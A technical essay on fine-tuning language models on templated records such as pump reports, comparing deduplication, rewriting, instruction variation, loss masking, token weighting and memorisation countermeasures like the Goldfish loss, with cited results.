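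Near-duplicates reinforce one another in a model's memory. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100-token sequences in books, ten copies of each, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books, and measured how well the model's loss distinguished the planted sequences from similar ones outside the training data. The AUC was 0.90 with identical copies, 0.87 with four tokens replaced in each extra copy, and 0.68 with 32 replaced, compared with 0.59 for a sequence that occurred once. Several reports on the same pump could therefore strengthen the model's memory of each one, even if no two are identical.

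The usual filter for near-duplicates is MinHash. As *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes it, a program computes a short signature for each document, groups documents with matching signatures into clusters and keeps one document from each cluster. With templated records, this can discard distinct facts. Two pump reports that differ in every slot share 27% of their distinct five-token runs. If the company adds a standard 60-token disclaimer to both, the overlap rises to 67%, although the reports still describe different pumps. *PUFFER* (2026) warns that common boilerplate can link documents into very large clusters. Keeping only one report from such a cluster would delete most of the company's facts.

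*VL-Dedup* (2026) measured this kind of damage on images with captions. Keeping one record per cluster deleted 187 records, and two AI auditors checked whether each deletion had lost a fact. Both found a loss in 70 of the deletions, and at least one found one in 141.

A safer filter for pump reports would compare only the slot values and delete a report if another has the same pump, date and cause. This reduces verbatim memorisation because the model sees the same details fewer times, but it doesn't prevent template learning because the remaining reports still share their wording. It may also leave private details in the data. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) notes that ordinary deduplication can miss an email address that recurs in otherwise unique text, so a team worried about leaks should also count how often each private value occurs.

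### Rewriting the records

Rewriting mainly affects usable knowledge, as the experiments with invented biographies and implanted claims showed. The training data should include several versions of each pump's report, some of which give the cause straight after the pump number, before the station and date. A script can produce these with little computation. A language model would produce more variety but might alter the facts, so the company should check automatically that each version still contains the right values.

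Generated documents also develop their own templates. In one team's synthetic documents, the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times. The team added a list of banned names and phrases to the generation prompt and supplied random names. It also recommends reading about five generated documents and correcting the prompt before generating thousands more.

Practitioners have also found that a model may recall a fact when asked but ignore it while doing a task. Writing training documents that more closely resembled the task helped. To improve its repair plans, for example, the water company could generate more descriptions of the breakdown along with planning notes that mention pump 4417's worn seal. Putting the test prompts at the start of the training documents improved recall even more, but it made some models write like web pages instead of answering as assistants. It also spoils the test,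 because those prompts are no longer new to the model.

A tag at the start of each synthetic document can affect whether a model uses what it has learned. Slocum and colleagues recommend adding a special tag to every document and leaving it out of the loss, so that the model reads the tag but doesn't learn to write it. The model can then learn to bring up the implanted claim mainly when the tag is present, which keeps the claim out of unrelated answers. Practitioners who wanted the model to use the information during ordinary tasks therefore removed the tag, which seemed to make the information more widely available.

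Generating rewrites costs money, and using them usually takes more training. Training on documents without chat formatting can also damage a chat model's habits. After such training, one open model trailed off into random text instead of ending properly in 2% to 10% of its replies, while another almost never did.

### Varying instructions and adding ordinary text

Varying the instructions in the training data can reduce template learning. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban models ignored an instruction that never changed, and varying it largely fixed the problem. Paraphrasing the instruction may not be enough, because the model can still ignore it and give the right answer, so the variation should change the right answer.

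In the sentiment prompt with answers P and N, for example, the team can swap the meanings of the two letters in a random half of the examples. A model that ignores the instruction then can't get its average loss on the answer below 0.69 nats, even if it judges every review correctly. A loss well below 0.69 on new reviews shows that the model is reading the instruction. The swap takes almost no extra work, but the team must change the answers to match the new instructions.

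Adding ordinary text limits how much template learning affects other subjects. Minder and colleagues found that it weakened the trace of the training subject in a model's activations, though sometimes the model also learned less. Another reason to add it is to preserve general abilities. Ye and colleagues added about 93,000 general conversations to about 28,000 examples of tool use, so general conversations made up more than three quarters of the training examples. The main drawback is the extra computation. Some practitioners leave web text out because they want the model to bring up the new information more readily.

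### Leaving fixed tokens out of the loss

The remaining methods change which tokens the model trains on. Most of them fit one formula, in which every token has a weight $w_t$:

$$L_w = -\frac{\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Ordinary training gives every token a weight of 1 in the loss. The program can leave out the prompt by giving prompt tokens a weight of 0, and it can do the same for the fixed words of a template. The model still receives these tokens as input, but it is not trained to predict them.

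Leaving tokens out of the loss changes the reported value even if the model stays the same. In the invented record with 50 fixed tokens and 10 slot tokens, if the team masks the fixed tokens after the model has learned the wording and the value pools, the reported loss jumps from 0.59 (the mean over all 60 tokens) to 3.45 (the mean over the slots). By then, the loss has fallen by 75% over all tokens, but by only 14% (from 4.00 to 3.45) over the slots. The 14% figure gives a much better idea of how little the model has learned about the records.

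Masking the fixed words changes the reported loss more than it changes the training. Once the model has learned the wording, about nine tenths of the remaining error is on the slots, so masking mostly affects the early steps. It also doesn't make the facts more usable, because the model can still link the cause to the station and date instead of the pump.

Masking the fixed words can also harm the output. A model that never trains on them may word its reports differently, and the masked loss would not show this, because the program supplies the correct wording before each slot. A company worried about leaks needs the opposite mask, which skips the private slots and trains on everything else.

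### Weighting tokens by difficulty

A less drastic option is to give difficult tokens more weight. Ye and colleagues first separate boilerplate from example-specific tokens with the shuffling test. If $L_b$ and $L_r$ are the losses on the two groups, their weights are

$$w_b = \frac{e^{L_b/\tau}}{e^{L_b/\tau}+e^{L_r/\tau}}, \qquad w_r = 1-w_b$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the group with the higher loss. Once the model has learned the wording and the value pools of the invented record, the mean loss is 0.02 on the wording and 3.45 on the slots, so with $\tau = 1$ the slots receive 97% of the weight. If the model began to forget the wording, $L_b$ would rise and so would the wording's share of the weight.

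Ye and colleagues describe $L_b$ and $L_r$ as total losses, but on templated records a team should use the mean loss for each group. Before fine-tuning, the 50 fixed tokens in the example have a total loss of 100 nats and the 10 slot tokens have a total of 40, so using totals would give almost all the weight to the fixed tokens.

The method raised average scores on four tool-use benchmarks from 52.5 to 59.3 for Llama-3-8B and from 55.4 to 60.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Fixed weights gave averages of 57.9 and 57.5. Most of the gain came from Nexus, a benchmark unlike the training data, where scores rose from 14.0 to 27.8 for Llama-3-8B and from 19.5 to 32.0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

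Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler version, using hand-written patterns to find formatting tokens and giving them different fixed weights. The averages fell to 44.5 and 49.3, below ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this to the patterns missing standard phrases such as "I should call". That explains why the patterns worked less well than the shuffling test, but not why they did worse than weighting every token equally. The models may have learned the output format less reliably. If so, anyone who reduces the weight of formatting tokens should check that the outputs still follow the format.

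### Critical tokens and uncertain tokens

Other methods choose individual tokens to train on. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) start from mathematics problems that a model already solves. At each position in a solution, they replace the token with the model's second choice and let the model finish the solution, then do the same with its third choice. If both attempts end in a wrong answer, they count the original token as critical. They give critical tokens a weight of 1 in the loss and all other tokens a weight of 0.

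Usually, fewer than 12% of tokens were critical. The table compares average accuracy on eleven mathematics benchmarks after training on the critical tokens, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after training on the same number of high-entropy tokens (those where the model's probabilities are most spread out).

| Model | All tokens | High-entropy tokens | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3% | 50.1% | 55.1% |
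| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% | 60.7% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.7% | 37.8% | 39.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 39.7% | 39.3% | 42.3% |

Training on critical tokens raised scores by 0.5 to 6.4 points. Training on high-entropy tokens helped two models and slightly harmed three, so uncertainty alone is a poor sign that a token matters. Ruan and colleagues report results from the best training settings for each method, which probably inflates all the scores. Finding the critical tokens requires generating two extra solutions for every token, although running them in parallel made the search more than 25 times faster on one model.

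This method can't teach the model about the pumps, because it trains only on answers that the model already gets right. Before fine-tuning, the model can't correctly explain why pump 4417 stopped.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, do nearly the reverse and remove uncertain tokens from the loss. They mask the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and the 20% where the model has moved furthest from its original predictions. The two groups overlap by about half. On the masked tokens, two extra terms keep the model's predictions varied and close to the original:

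$$L = L_{\text{unmasked}} - \lambda_H\,\overline{H} + \lambda_{KL}\,\overline{KL}$$

$\overline{H}$ is the average entropy on the masked tokens, $\overline{KL}$ is the average divergence from the original model, and the two $\lambda$s set the strength of each term. After training on 3,000 mathematics examples, average accuracy was 41.7% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 41.0% under ordinary fine-tuning, and 43.1% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 39.1%. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was higher by 5.1 and 1.4 points respectively. Liu and colleagues mainly wanted this variety across attempts, to give reinforcement learning a better starting point. After reinforcement learning, their models were ahead by 1.6 and 2.8 points.

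Much of the benefit depends on the extra terms. Without them, the smaller model averaged 39.4%, below ordinary fine-tuning, though the larger model still gained about 2 points. When Liu and colleagues doubled both masking shares to 40%, the smaller model's accuracy on one competition fell to 35.0%, compared with 46.3% without masking.

Both methods succeed on mathematics, and their different aims partly reconcile the results. Ruan and colleagues keep tokens that would break the answer if changed, while Liu and colleagues remove tokens that might narrow the model's range of solutions. On templated records, though, removing uncertain tokens would badly undermine an attempt to teach facts. Once the model has learned the wording, its most uncertain tokens are the slot values. These make up 17% of the invented record, so masking the most uncertain 20% of tokens would remove nearly all of them.

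### The Goldfish loss

The Goldfish loss tackles verbatim memorisation by never training on certain tokens. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, choose these tokens with a hash function, which turns the $h$ preceding tokens into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same text:

$$w_t = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \operatorname{hash}(x_{t-h},\dots,x_{t-1}) < 1/k\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

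About one token in $k$ therefore gets a weight of 0. The program skips the same tokens each time a passage occurs, because with a fresh random choice each time, the model would eventually train on every token in it.

To reproduce the passage, the model has to predict each token skipped in training, and a wrong prediction usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original. Hans and colleagues give an example in which the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to each token it trained on and 0.95 to each one it didn't. The chance of reproducing 256 tokens exactly is 77% after ordinary training, but only 1% if a third of the tokens were skipped. For 16 tokens, the chance falls only from 98% to 75%. The method is therefore much better at preventing exact reproduction of long passages than of short values such as phone numbers.

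In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. The model memorised 84 of the articles with ordinary training and none with the Goldfish loss at $k = 4$. At that setting it trains on three quarters of the tokens, so it needs about a third more text to match the held-out loss of ordinary training. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) confirms that skipping more tokens reduces memorisation further but raises the loss.

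The developers of Apertus used a much gentler setting, which skips 2% of tokens and hashes the preceding 50. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports trials of this setting on an 8-billion-parameter model. After 128 exposures to a passage, the model's overlap score was above 0.95 on most passages with ordinary training and consistently below 0.4 with the Goldfish loss. Benchmark scores were comparable.

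The method failed on texts that appear on the web in slightly different versions. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested 10,672 book passages. All 22 with overlap scores of at least 0.7 came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. A line break in a different place, or a space that the tokeniser handles differently, changes the 50 tokens before a word and therefore the hash computed from them. The program then skips the word in one copy but trains on it in another, so the model can learn the whole passage.

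Templated records have this problem by design. Suppose a customer's address appears in three invoices, each time preceded by a different invoice number. If the three hashes are effectively independent and $k = 4$, the chance that the program skips a given token of the address in all three is $(1/4)^3$, or one in 64. Hans and colleagues advise standardising characters such as unusual spaces before hashing, but that won't help here because the invoice numbers themselves differ.

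The length of the hash window also causes problems. A pump report has only 35 tokens, so if the company joins reports together for training, a 50-token window reaches back into the previous report. Shuffling the reports between epochs then changes which tokens the program skips. With a 13-token window, the final "shift supervisor" always follows the same text, so the program skips each of those words either in every report or in none, and neither outcome protects anything private.

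A company that wants to keep addresses out of the model can give the address slots a weight of 0 in the loss, or replace the addresses with random ones before training. Replacing them is safer, because an address that stays in the text can still influence how the model predicts the words after it.

### Penalising confident phrases

Slack and Al Moubayed instead add a penalty when the model becomes much more confident about a short run of tokens than it was before fine-tuning:

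$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\sum_{g}\big[\max\{0,\;p_\theta(g)-p_{\theta_0}(g)-m\}\big]^2$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss, $g$ is an n-gram, and $p_\theta(g)$ and $p_{\theta_0}(g)$ are its probabilities under the fine-tuned and original models. The penalty applies only when fine-tuning increases the n-gram's probability by more than the margin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

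The paper reports that the penalty reduces memorisation by up to 40% compared with its early-stopping rule. On average across six models, memorisation was 18.4% with no countermeasure, 8.3% with early stopping, 6.1% with the Goldfish loss and 5.4% with the penalty. The penalty's average was therefore about a third lower than early stopping's and about 70% lower than with no countermeasure. Task scores with the penalty were 5.0 points below ordinary fine-tuning's best, compared with 5.2 for the Goldfish loss and 7.8 for early stopping.

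The gap between the penalty and the Goldfish loss is small, and the Goldfish loss did better on Mistral 7B. Slack and Al Moubayed say their Goldfish version chooses tokens by random sampling. If they redrew the sample each epoch, they tested a weaker method than the one with fixed hashes.

The penalty needs the original model's probabilities throughout training, which adds computation. It also has a serious flaw on templated text, because it discourages the model from learning the template's wording. In the invented record, the probability of a typical run of five fixed tokens rises from about 0.00005 to 0.90 as the model learns the template. That rise would trigger a large penalty before the model had memorised any record, while a slot value with a probability of one in a thousand would trigger none. A team could apply the penalty only to the slots, or replace the original model with one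 fine-tuned on other records from the same template.

### When the template is the aim

Sometimes a team wants the model to learn the fixed wording. A program may need every answer in the same JSON layout, or a company may want its model to turn an engineer's notes into a report in the house style. In these cases the prompt contains all the facts, so the model doesn't have to recall any from training. None of these countermeasures is necessary, and masking the fixed words would remove what the team wants the model to learn.

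For this purpose, a low loss on the fixed words of new examples is good evidence of success, and the team can confirm it by counting how many outputs have the right layout. The remaining risk is that the model also memorises private values from the training examples. The team can avoid this by filling the slots with invented values, using the same values in the prompt and the answer so that the model still learns to copy from the notes.
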